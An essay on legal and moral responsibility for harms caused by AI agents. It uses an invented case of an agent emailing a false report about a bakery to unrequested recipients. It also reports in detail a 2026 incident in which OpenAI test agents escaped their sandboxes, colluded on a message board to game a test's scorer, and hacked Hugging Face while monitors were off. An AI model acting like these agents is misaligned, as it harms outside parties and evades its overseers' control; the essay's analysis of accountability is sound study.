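# Who is responsible when an AI system acts: the corporation or its decision-makers

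## Who could answer for what an AI system does

Responsibility for the acts of artificial intelligence (AI) systems is a problem in both law and moral philosophy. When a system causes harm, the blame or the duty to pay damages may fall on the company that built it, the company that used it, the people inside those companies who chose to fund and release it, or nobody. Courts faced a similar problem with business corporations long before computers existed. A corporation also acts without having a body of its own, so courts had to decide whose acts count as the corporation's and when the people behind it are also liable.

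Responsibility is harder to assign when the AI system is an agent, meaning that it pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, with little human direction. A chatbot that only writes text usually does harm through a person who chooses to act on what it wrote, but an agent may do harm without any such choice. In *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a working group of more than twenty members of the country's legal community identified this reduction in human approval as one of the features that matter for liability.

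### A false report and the people behind it

In this invented example, a company called Tallis vets small food suppliers for supermarkets. It pays another company, Orrin, for the use of an AI model, and on top of it builds an agent that searches public records, writes a report on a supplier and emails the report to the customer. A buyer at a supermarket orders a report on a family bakery. The agent confuses the bakery with another business of the same name and writes that inspectors closed it because of rats. It emails the report to the buyer and, without being asked, to eleven other supermarkets on a mailing list it found in an old message. The bakery loses its contracts.

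| Who | Place in the chain | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| Orrin | Developer: the company that builds or trains the AI system | Sold access to a model that it knew sometimes mixed up businesses with similar names |
| Tallis | Deployer: the company or person that puts the system to use | Gave the agent an email account and set it to work on supplier reports |
| The supermarket's buyer | User | Ordered the report, then dropped the bakery without telephoning it |
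| A Tallis engineer | Employee | Wrote the agent's instructions and left out any rule about checking addresses |
| Tallis's chief operating officer | Executive | Ended the human check on outgoing reports to save money |
| Tallis's directors | Board | Approved the budget after seeing one slide on error rates |
| Tallis's investors | Shareholders | Bought shares and voted for the directors, knowing nothing about the agent |

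The people in the table each made an earlier, more general decision, and together those decisions led to twelve supermarkets being told something false about a bakery, though nobody had decided to do that. Decision-makers are the directors, officers or managers who approve spending on an AI system or its release. Here they are the chief operating officer and the directors.

Real supply chains are often longer. IMDA lists four kinds of supplier before the deployer: the model's developer, the firms that provide tools for the agent, the platform used to build the agent, and the agent's builder. One company may fill several of these roles. Control over the model and knowledge of how it is used also tend to be at opposite ends of the chain. Orrin can change how the model behaves but has little idea that anyone is using it to write about bakeries, while Tallis knows the bakeries well but cannot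 retrain the model. Some members of the Singapore group would expect a developer to test only for general faults, since it cannot foresee every use. Others thought the developer should do more because it has the most control over the model.

Everyone in the chain can make the obvious excuse that the agent did it. Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), points out that if liability followed blame alone, the people who design and operate agents could escape it by citing the agents' autonomy. Tallis could truthfully say that it never told the agent to use the mailing list, which would leave the bakery with nothing unless someone is answerable for more than they specifically ordered.

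### Four meanings of "responsible"

Arguments about who is responsible for an AI system often go wrong because "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a sea captain, which the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility* repeats. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, but he got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. Some said he was mad, but the doctors thought him responsible for his actions. The first "responsible" refers to his job, the second to what he caused, and the third to his mental capacity.

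Four senses of "responsible" matter for AI. To be *causally* responsible for something is just to have helped bring it about. A storm can be causally responsible for a flood, and the agent is causally responsible for the bakery's loss, along with Orrin, Tallis and the buyer.

Being *morally* responsible for a harm, meaning to blame for it, takes more. The person must have had some control over what happened and have known, or been in a position to know, what might result. The chief operating officer looks like a fair candidate, unlike the shareholders, since she removed the check that would probably have caught the error. Blame also requires the kind of capacity Hart's doctors were looking for, and philosophers disagree about whether a company or an AI system can have it.

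Responsibility can also mean holding a *duty*. The captain had a duty to look after his passengers before he started drinking, and would have had it even if he had brought them all home safely. A board likewise has a duty to look after its company, whether or not anything goes wrong.

Finally, someone is *legally liable* if a court can punish them or order them to pay. A person can be to blame without being liable, or the reverse. The buyer who dropped the bakery without calling behaved badly but probably broke no law, while an employer can owe damages for an employee's mistake even if it did everything reasonable to prevent it.

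Duty and liability are easy to confuse, particularly when regulators speak of "accountability". The Solicitors Journal gives the example of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which tells the boards and senior managers of banks that they remain accountable for all decisions made by AI, and warns against reading this as a rule about liability. A bank's director may have to explain a bad lending system to the regulator without owing anything to the customers the system turned down.

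### Kinds of legal liability

Civil liability is liability to the injured party, who sues and usually asks for money. Criminal liability is liability to the state, which prosecutes and can impose a fine or, on a human being, prison. Most crimes require a guilty mind (*mens rea*), meaning intent, knowledge or recklessness, and the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A civil claimant in the United States generally has to show only that her case is more likely true than not. The same events can lead to both kinds of liability. On the facts above, the bakery has a civil claim, but a prosecutor would have a weak case, because nobody meant to hurt the bakery and it is doubtful that anyone knew enough to count as reckless.

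Civil liability for harm takes three main forms.

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed her that care and failed to take it, and that this failure caused her a kind of loss the defendant could have foreseen.

Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm even if it took reasonable care. US courts apply it mostly to defective products and to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting.

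Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrong because of one's relationship to them. The usual example is an employer, which must pay for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully.

Vicarious liability requires another person to have committed a wrong, and the law does not treat an AI system as a person, even when it does an employee's work. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a non-binding statement of English law that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published in July 2026. According to the Solicitors Journal, the statement treats vicarious liability as hard to apply to an AI system directly, though an employer may still be vicariously liable for a human employee who does harm by using one. Under that approach, Tallis could have to pay for its engineer's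 careless instructions, but the bakery would need another legal basis for a claim over the agent's own mistake.

### The corporation and the people who run it

A corporation is an organisation that the law treats as a person separate from those who own and run it. Lawyers call this corporate personhood. Founders create a corporation by filing papers with a government, which in the United States is usually a state government. The corporation can then own property and sign contracts in its own name, and others can sue or prosecute it. It has only some of the rights that people have. US courts have held that it has some constitutional rights, including a right to free speech, but it cannot vote.

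A corporation can act only through others, so corporate law consists largely of rules about who may decide what. Shareholders own the corporation and elect the directors. The directors, together as the board, decide its general strategy, approve its largest commitments, and appoint and oversee the officers. Officers, such as the chief executive and the chief financial officer, run the business day to day and direct its employees. In US law, directors and officers owe duties of care and loyalty, but mainly to the corporation and its shareholders. The bakery is an outsider, so it cannot simply sue Tallis's board for managing Tallis badly.

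Limited liability also protects shareholders, who lose no more than they invested when their company owes damages. If the bakery wins more than Tallis has, the investors' shares become worthless, but the investors keep their houses. Limited liability does not excuse an officer from responsibility for a wrong she commits herself.

### Why nobody can sue the AI system

The agent is not a possible defendant because it lacks legal personality, the status that allows an entity to hold rights and duties. The Solicitors Journal explains that most legal systems make this status a condition of liability, so only a human being, a company or another entity that the law recognises can owe a duty or pay damages. In *Tyndaris v MMWWVWM*, a dispute over an AI-run investment strategy that reached the English High Court in 2020, the parties made their claims of breach of contract and misrepresentation against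 each other, not against the software.

Holding the agent responsible would also be impractical, because it has no bank account from which to pay the bakery. Punishing it would be odd too. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, note that software is not aware of penalties in the way that makes a person fear a fine or prison. Developers use negative scores to train AI models, but Desai and Riedl think it is a mistake to regard those scores as pain. If a judge had the agent shut down, Tallis would bear the loss.

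Legislators could change this, as they have already made corporations legal persons even though they are not human. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) argues for giving AI systems some default legal status, partly because an AI system may have no identifiable human owner to sue. Some US states have been moving the opposite way. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in a list of things that includes AI, bodies of water, plants and the weather. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a LessWrong forum post summarising a survey of such bills, counts four states that have passed one (Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee) and eight more that have considered one. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports a further proposal, from Democratic state representative Adrielle Camuel,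 which would also confirm that nobody can use AI as a shield from criminal liability.

Fear of that kind of shield is one of the main motives for the bans on AI personhood. Tony Rost, in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), quotes the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill as wanting to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". Rost accepts that aim but objects that the laws are permanent, and suggests that legislators revisit them after, say, ten years. The LessWrong post goes further and expresses doubt that the bans improve corporate accountability at all. The post seems right, at least about liability. AI systems had no legal personality before these statutes, so the bakery has the same possible defendants as before, and a ban on personhood alone does not settle which of them should pay.

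### Two meanings of "agency"

The word "agent" also causes confusion. In philosophy, agency is roughly the capacity to form aims and beliefs and to act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a standard view that a being has agency if it can act intentionally. It also describes a standard theory that a being acts intentionally when the right mental states, such as desires, beliefs and intentions, cause its actions. Some philosophers accept less demanding kinds of agency, which simple organisms could have without any mental picture of the world.

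The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from an influential summary of US case law, defines agency as the relationship that arises when one person, the principal, and another, the agent, agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent can then make commitments that bind the principal. Desai and Riedl imagine an assistant whose boss tells him to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning and gives no other instructions. The assistant sends it by a $150 courier when a $75 one was available. The boss probably has to pay, because the assistant could reasonably believe that his instructions covered the expense. If the assistant could not reasonably have believed this, he might have had to pay for the courier himself.

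An AI agent need not be an agent in the philosophical or the legal sense. The name comes from computer science, where an agent is roughly any system that takes in information about its surroundings and picks the actions it expects to do best by some measure. Philosophers disagree about whether that amounts to having aims and beliefs. The legal sense fits worse. Kleinberger's (2011) textbook on agency law states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as a go-between, although a company can. Desai and Riedl give two reasons against treating software as a legal agent: it cannot consent to the relationship, and it is not deterred by the threat of personal liability, which keeps human agents in line.

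US statutes, however, do not use the word "agent" consistently. As the law firm Baker McKenzie points out, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 uses "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each step, and allows such programs to form binding contracts so long as their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Congress left the courts to decide when an action is attributable to that person.

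### What the bakery would have to establish

The bakery's prospects depend on three questions. The first is whether sending the report counts as Tallis's act, or at least as something Tallis must pay for, when no one at Tallis chose to send it. The second, which matters if the bakery wants more than Tallis's money or if Tallis has none, is whether any individual is responsible, such as the officer who ended the human check or the directors who approved the budget. The third is whether corporate rights change either answer. Tallis might defend the report as its own protected speech, and it may also spend money on politics, including on electing the legislators who write the rules on what it owes.

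## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. As in the bakery example, the harm followed from earlier, more general decisions, but fewer companies were involved. OpenAI had built the models, chosen the test and run the computers, so it controlled the models, as Orrin did, and knew how they were being used, as Tallis did.

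### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well an AI model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI said in an August 2026 technical report that it uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. Each agent was a copy of one of two models and worked on its own task. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another.

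OpenAI's agents got onto the internet on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. They ran commands on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials, including some for the company's internal messaging. Hugging Face's investigation found that they had also opened five customer datasets, but no other customer-facing models or datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI (2026) added in a 28 July update that agents had used login details that were already public to access four accounts on four other online services.

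OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), who summarised their findings for Redwood, reported that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack. The count covers only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI set for the investigation.

OpenAI at first described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. The outside investigators disagreed, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They found that the agents already had a way to produce answers without solving the tasks, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) accepts that most of the agents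 already had their answers. It adds that the scorer did not make the check the agents were worried about, so the attack did not improve their scores.

In the reasoning they wrote out as they worked, some of the agents considered whether they were allowed to carry out the attack. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized". Another refused to take part because it was "clearly unethical". A third hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system, then did so when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead.

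### What people at OpenAI decided

OpenAI deliberately switched off the filters that stop its commercial models from helping with hacking, because it wanted to know the most its models could do. That is a reasonable way to run such a test, since the results would otherwise have partly reflected the filters. But it made OpenAI depend much more on the sandbox.

OpenAI also ran this test without two protections it uses in commercial products. Those products come with standing instructions to the model, and some have a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its standard product instructions and software could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure during ExploitGym. It also ran the second model on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions.

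OpenAI also set some of the agents tasks that may have had no solution. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and the test's creators had suggested that some were impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and it let some agents reason for far longer than it allows for customers. It had also unintentionally rewarded models during training for getting results by tampering with the systems around them.

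OpenAI already had automatic monitors that read a model's written reasoning and look for misbehaviour. It ran them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on this test. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate probably somewhat overstates how well the July monitors would have done, because OpenAI had since improved them using what it learned from the incident, but it does suggest that the attack could have been detected in time.

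Staff had several chances to notice the problem without those monitors.

| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
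| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and responders found that an intruder had gained administrator control of it | Staff took the service offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew of, and OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity involving credentials | OpenAI began stopping the test, and the next day connected it to Hugging Face |

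The agents got back on the internet the day after the tests resumed. People at OpenAI could have stopped the runs at least twice before the attack, in late June and in early July, and both times they knew that agents were interfering with OpenAI's own systems. It is less clear that any one of them had reason to expect an attack on another company. The team that saw agents reach the internet in May had the best evidence of that danger, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not have all the information.

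OpenAI's account gives these people's roles but not their names, and it does not identify who approved the restart. Two groups rank above them. The Safety Advisory Group is made up of safety leaders from across the company and makes recommendations to its management. The Safety and Security Committee is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI describes both as reviewing the response to the incident but does not say that either approved the test. On 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident, saying the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

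### Disclosure and changes

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, wanting to know whether its data was safe. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were involved and told Hugging Face. It told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR and Redwood's report. The company conceded that some early signs should have led to a quicker response, and that weaknesses in how staff passed on warnings had contributed to the incident. Forlini noted that the report omitted the exact instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents. Those instructions would help show how far the agents had departed from what people asked them to do.

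By then OpenAI had shut down the research model and paused a type of training on the latest models it meant to release. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it trains or tests that model with access to tools. It is also writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it, which suggests this was not clear enough in June.

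OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity after the most serious alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. On 27 June the test continued because the staff on call saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, that would not be enough reason to continue after a serious alert of that kind.

### Who has been asked to answer

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI executives and asked for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, and for the details of the attack so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

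The attorneys general of 15 states, mostly Republican-led, wrote to OpenAI telling it to preserve its records of the incident, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the testing until it could show that the tests were safe. The letter does not begin a lawsuit. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes possible violations of state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy laws. It also says OpenAI "released" the experimental model. If that means a public release, it is wrong. This matters because a law about products offered to consumers may not cover an internal test.

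In September, OpenAI faced a private lawsuit over its agents' attacks, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic was warning at the time that liability for autonomous AI remained an open legal question.

California went further than the other states. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month, and sued in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two organisations as defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, but no individuals. It also lists "Does 1–100", placeholders that let a plaintiff add defendants whose names it does not yet know.

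Bonta relies on two legal theories. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. The second is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. He alleges that OpenAI endangered everyone who relies on internet-connected computers by using an environment it had not properly secured to test models it knew to be dangerous.

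Both theories concern what people at OpenAI did and said, so California may not have to prove that the agents' acts were legally OpenAI's own. Its lawyers still refer to "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". They call the attack "entirely foreseeable" and dismiss talk of rogue AI as science fiction.

OpenAI has admitted some of the facts behind the complaint, including the reduced safeguards and the missed warnings. Other parts remain allegations, including that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, put growth ahead of safety and obstructed Bonta's investigation. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 times it lost control of agents during testing, after publicly disclosing only 27. The complaint and OpenAI's own report give different accounts of how the company discovered its loss of control, though in both it took days to notice. According to the complaint,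 OpenAI claims that it learned only when Hugging Face informed it. In its report, OpenAI describes an internal alert on 19 July that led it to contact Hugging Face.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and end the alleged nuisance. It also seeks a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation, the return of improperly obtained money, and the surrender of any profits from the violations. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. The profits may be hard to calculate, since OpenAI never sold the research model.

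The suit is civil. A criminal hacking case would face a further difficulty because the crime requires knowledge, as security expert Marcus Hutchins pointed out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

Four nonprofit groups, including the consumer organisation Public Citizen, also sued in San Francisco in November, but against five AI companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, the groups allege that the companies cannot reliably control the systems they are developing and that these systems are already breaking the law. The groups rely on the same unfair competition statute as California and ask for court orders but no money.

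The nonprofits do not name any individual as a defendant either. The opening of their complaint quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the heads of Anthropic, SpaceX and Meta on the dangers of AI, as evidence of what their companies knew. Florida did name Altman as a defendant in a separate suit over ChatGPT, which its Office of the Attorney General announced in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*.

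OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that California's suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. His point about other labs has some support, since the nonprofits cite press reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and that another got past a paywall to reach vote-count data from Georgia. But none of the incidents they list at other companies seems comparable in scale to the attack on Hugging Face. The argument could also hurt OpenAI in court. If every major lab knew that agents could get out of control, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack.

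## Whether a corporation or an AI system can be a responsible agent

California's lawyers treat OpenAI as something that can attack when they write of "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face". A court can order a company to pay without deciding whether a company can literally attack, but the answer matters for blame. If a company can itself do wrong, a fine punishes the wrongdoer; otherwise, the fine only costs shareholders money, and any blame belongs to particular people or to nobody. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s and have had much the same argument about machines in the past two decades.

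### The case that companies act

The American philosopher Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company's internal decision structure turns what its people do into something the company does. The structure consists of a chart of positions and levels that shows who may decide what, and rules for recognising a decision as the company's own, for instance because the right people made it in the right way and it fits company policy. Directors who vote under those rules may each have private reasons, such as pleasing the chief executive, but the company acts for its own reasons. French concluded that companies have intentions and can be to blame for acting on them.

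An early objection to French's account was that companies often do not make decisions the way their organizational charts describe. It is unclear who at OpenAI could approve restarting the tests in July, so it is hard to tell on this account whether the restart was OpenAI's decision or just the act of somebody there.

Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) depends less on official charts. It defines a group agent as an organisation whose procedures give it aims and judgments that are not simply those of its members. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) argues that such agents are real because social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as having goals and beliefs. Economists, for example, model a firm as trying to maximise its profit. If we cannot explain something without a certain property, we have provisional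 grounds for thinking the property is real, which is also why we believe in gravity. The argument covers only organised groups. It excludes pedestrians on a street, and even workers on strike, because we can explain what they do by looking at each person.

Social scientists may find this way of talking convenient without needing it. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, asks whether groups really exist and contrasts List and Pettit's theory with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work on how individuals align their intentions.

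An agent need not be responsible for what it does. A cat has goals and acts on them, but nobody seriously blames it for killing a bird. List sets out three conditions for being fit to be held responsible, adapted from earlier work by Pettit:

- Moral agency: the agent can judge its options as right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgments.
- Knowledge: it has the information it needs to make those judgments, or reasonable access to it.
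- Control: it has the control required to choose between its options.

List thinks a well-organised company can meet all three. Many companies have compliance departments and ethics committees, so outsiders can put moral objections to the company, and the company can answer them and change course. Pettit calls an agent of this kind "conversable". List thinks it makes no difference how an organisation responds to reasons, so long as it does, which is his reply to the objection that a company responds only because its employees do.

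Pettit's main example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the ferry company had been careless at every level, but the courts didn't hold anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Pettit argues for blaming the company as well as its staff.

### The discursive dilemma

The discursive dilemma, a puzzle about voting, gives List and Pettit stronger support. Suppose the three members of a board all agree to deploy an AI agent only if it is both safe and properly monitored. They have studied the same evidence but reached different views.

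| | Is it safe? | Is it monitored? | Should we deploy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 2 to 1 |

The board's majority views are inconsistent even though each member's views are consistent. Most members think the agent is safe, most think it is monitored, and most oppose deploying it, although everyone agreed that a safe and monitored agent should be deployed.

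The board can escape this in two ways. If it votes only on whether to deploy the agent, it will reject it but will not be able to explain why, since for each condition, a majority thinks it is met. If it votes on the two conditions and lets the decision follow, it will have a coherent explanation but will deploy an agent that two of its three members think it should not deploy.

List and Pettit proved a general version of this. No procedure can accept every combination of consistent opinions, give each member equal weight, settle every question by the same rule using only the members' views on that question, and always produce consistent answers. To stay consistent, a group therefore has to give up one of the other three features, and it may end up with judgments that most of its members, or in extreme cases all of them, reject.

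Suppose the board votes premise by premise and deploys the agent. The monitoring turns out to be inadequate, and the agent does serious damage before anyone notices. B can point out that she said so. C was wrong about the monitoring, but he opposed deployment because he thought the agent unsafe. A wanted to deploy it but could not have won either vote alone.

Each of them still made a difference. The board would not have deployed the agent if A had voted no on either premise, B on safety, or C on monitoring. But B or C could have stopped it this way only by voting against what they honestly believed about a premise. If all three were careful, none of them seems very blameworthy. Yet the board as a whole had serious doubts on both points, and a single person with all those doubts would have been careless to go ahead.

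That seems to leave some blame that belongs only to the board. But B and C can probably escape blame only if they did not foresee the result. If they watched the votes being counted, they knew the board was about to do something most of its members opposed, and they could have asked for a direct vote. They have a much better excuse if separate committees settled safety and monitoring weeks apart and the launch followed automatically.

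*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) describes a further result by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees about such decisions. A procedure can avoid both gaps, where nobody is responsible, and fragmentation, where different people answer for different aspects of the outcome, only if one person dictates the decision. If the board's responsibility were fragmented, some members would answer for the mistake about monitoring and others for a mistake about safety, but nobody would answer for the deployment. A company that wants one person to be clearly to blame may therefore have to let one person decide. *Higher-Order Responsibility* explores a way to fill a gap without a dictator, by asking whether someone is responsible for allowing it. In the board's case, that might be whoever chose the voting rule.

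### The view that only people act

In the 1980s, the American business ethicist Manuel Velasquez rejected the idea that a corporation can be morally responsible. He argued that an agent is morally responsible for an act only if it forms the intention and carries it out by moving its own body. A company has no body, and its employees control their own. Jacobsen, in a thesis that contrasts Velasquez with Pettit, reports Velasquez's view that "company" is only a metaphor for a group of people. Some later individualists extend the argument to machines. List cites Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, who deny that either robots or collectives can be morally responsible.

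Velasquez's condition about bodies looks too strict, because someone who pays for a murder is to blame for it without touching the victim. Velasquez could reply that the person who pays has an intention of her own, so the dispute is about whether a company has one too. The discursive dilemma is good evidence that a company's decision can differ from what most of its decision-makers want, but weaker evidence that the company has a mind that could deserve blame, because people chose the voting procedure and carried out the result.

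Individualists can also explain why the public condemns companies. In a dissertation on French's theory, Axeman asks whether the public is treating the company as a moral person, pressing it to accept legal responsibility and pay, or really condemning the people who made the decisions. Someone who says Tallis behaved disgracefully towards the bakery might mean any of these.

But if only people are to blame, someone has to work out which people. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. Because many officials contribute to a government's decisions, he observed, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for the result. He still thought an official could be to blame for her own contribution, depending on what she knew and could have done.

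Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. It is hard to hold any one person accountable for software because teams write it together, build it on other companies' code and sell it to organisations that use it in their own ways. She described three further obstacles to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says that it gets harder to work out who is responsible as a system becomes more complex. AI agents add to the problem because, as *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes, what an agent does may depend on standing instructions from one party, a request from another, text the model has generated, and the outputs of tools and other agents.

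When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to tell who is to blame, even if several of them are. An investigator with every email and meeting record might find that six people at a company each did something wrong. She might instead find that nobody did anything seriously wrong, which is more troubling.

### Whether blaming the company excuses its people

Blaming companies would be a bad idea if it excused their managers. Garrett (1989) examined the claim that a company's responsibility sometimes cannot be passed on, even in principle, to the individuals involved, and concluded that it was indefensible. He attributed the claim to French and Patricia Werhane. He saw that it had political appeal, since it would give liberals a target for their outrage and let conservatives insist that individual managers were innocent.

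The philosopher Joel Feinberg had already separated several cases of group responsibility that people confuse. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, in one case a group is liable although some members did nothing wrong. In another, every member is at fault. In a third, a fault can belong to the group without belonging to each member. Only the third case raises Garrett's worry, and even there some members may have faults of their own.

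Blaming one party also need not reduce the blame on another. If two people push a man off a bridge together, each is fully to blame. Under List's theory, both a company and its people can therefore be to blame. He thinks members can be responsible for what a group does if they knowingly carried it out, authorised it, or designed the organisation that did it. At Tallis, the chief operating officer and the directors both had authorising roles, and Tallis's own guilt would not excuse them.

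However, prosecutors may find it easier to fine a company than to prove a case against an executive, and stop there. This danger is a reason to investigate individuals separately, but it does not undermine the idea that companies can be to blame.

### Machines that nobody fully controls

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that machines that learn can cause harm for which no person can fairly be blamed. The argument starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. An ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by explaining what the machine will do. Someone who burns her house down by using a candle carelessly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

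Machines that learn do not fit this pattern, because their behaviour depends partly on what happens after they leave the factory. Matthias imagined an office lift that adjusts itself to traffic and strands an executive for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. Matthias added that a machine that learns by trial and error is bound to make some errors, so an error need not mean that anyone built it badly. He thought society must either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a responsibility gap.

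Unlike that lift, most present-day AI agents run on a model whose settings the developer fixes before release, so they do not usually retrain themselves while in use. They are still unpredictable, because developers do not program their behaviour line by line and cannot test every situation they will meet.

List quotes the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap. A gap exists when something that can act, but is not itself responsible, does something a normal human being would be responsible for, and nobody else is fully responsible for it. A flood does not create a gap, because it does not act. The break-in at Hugging Face might, because a human hacker who did the same thing would clearly be responsible for it.

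Whether a person is responsible for what an AI system does depends on how much control responsibility requires. Himmelreich argued in 2019 that a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon can have enough control to be responsible for the deaths it causes, even though she does not choose the targets. OpenAI's staff seem to have had this kind of control. They could not have predicted which company their agents would attack, but they had enough warning to stop the tests beforehand. Matthias might answer that this makes them responsible only for running a risky test. They are responsible for that, but people are often also to blame for harm that results from a risk they should not have taken. A drunk driver, for example, is to blame for injuring a pedestrian even though she could not predict whom she would hit.

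Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer likewise argued in 2017 that everyday ideas about accountability apply to new technology better than Matthias supposed. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a gap. He regards holding others responsible as a flexible practice that can extend to new kinds of machine. Its aims include correcting future behaviour as well as blaming someone for the past. This may leave part of the gap open, since retraining a model can prevent the next break-in but does not make anyone blameworthy for the last one.

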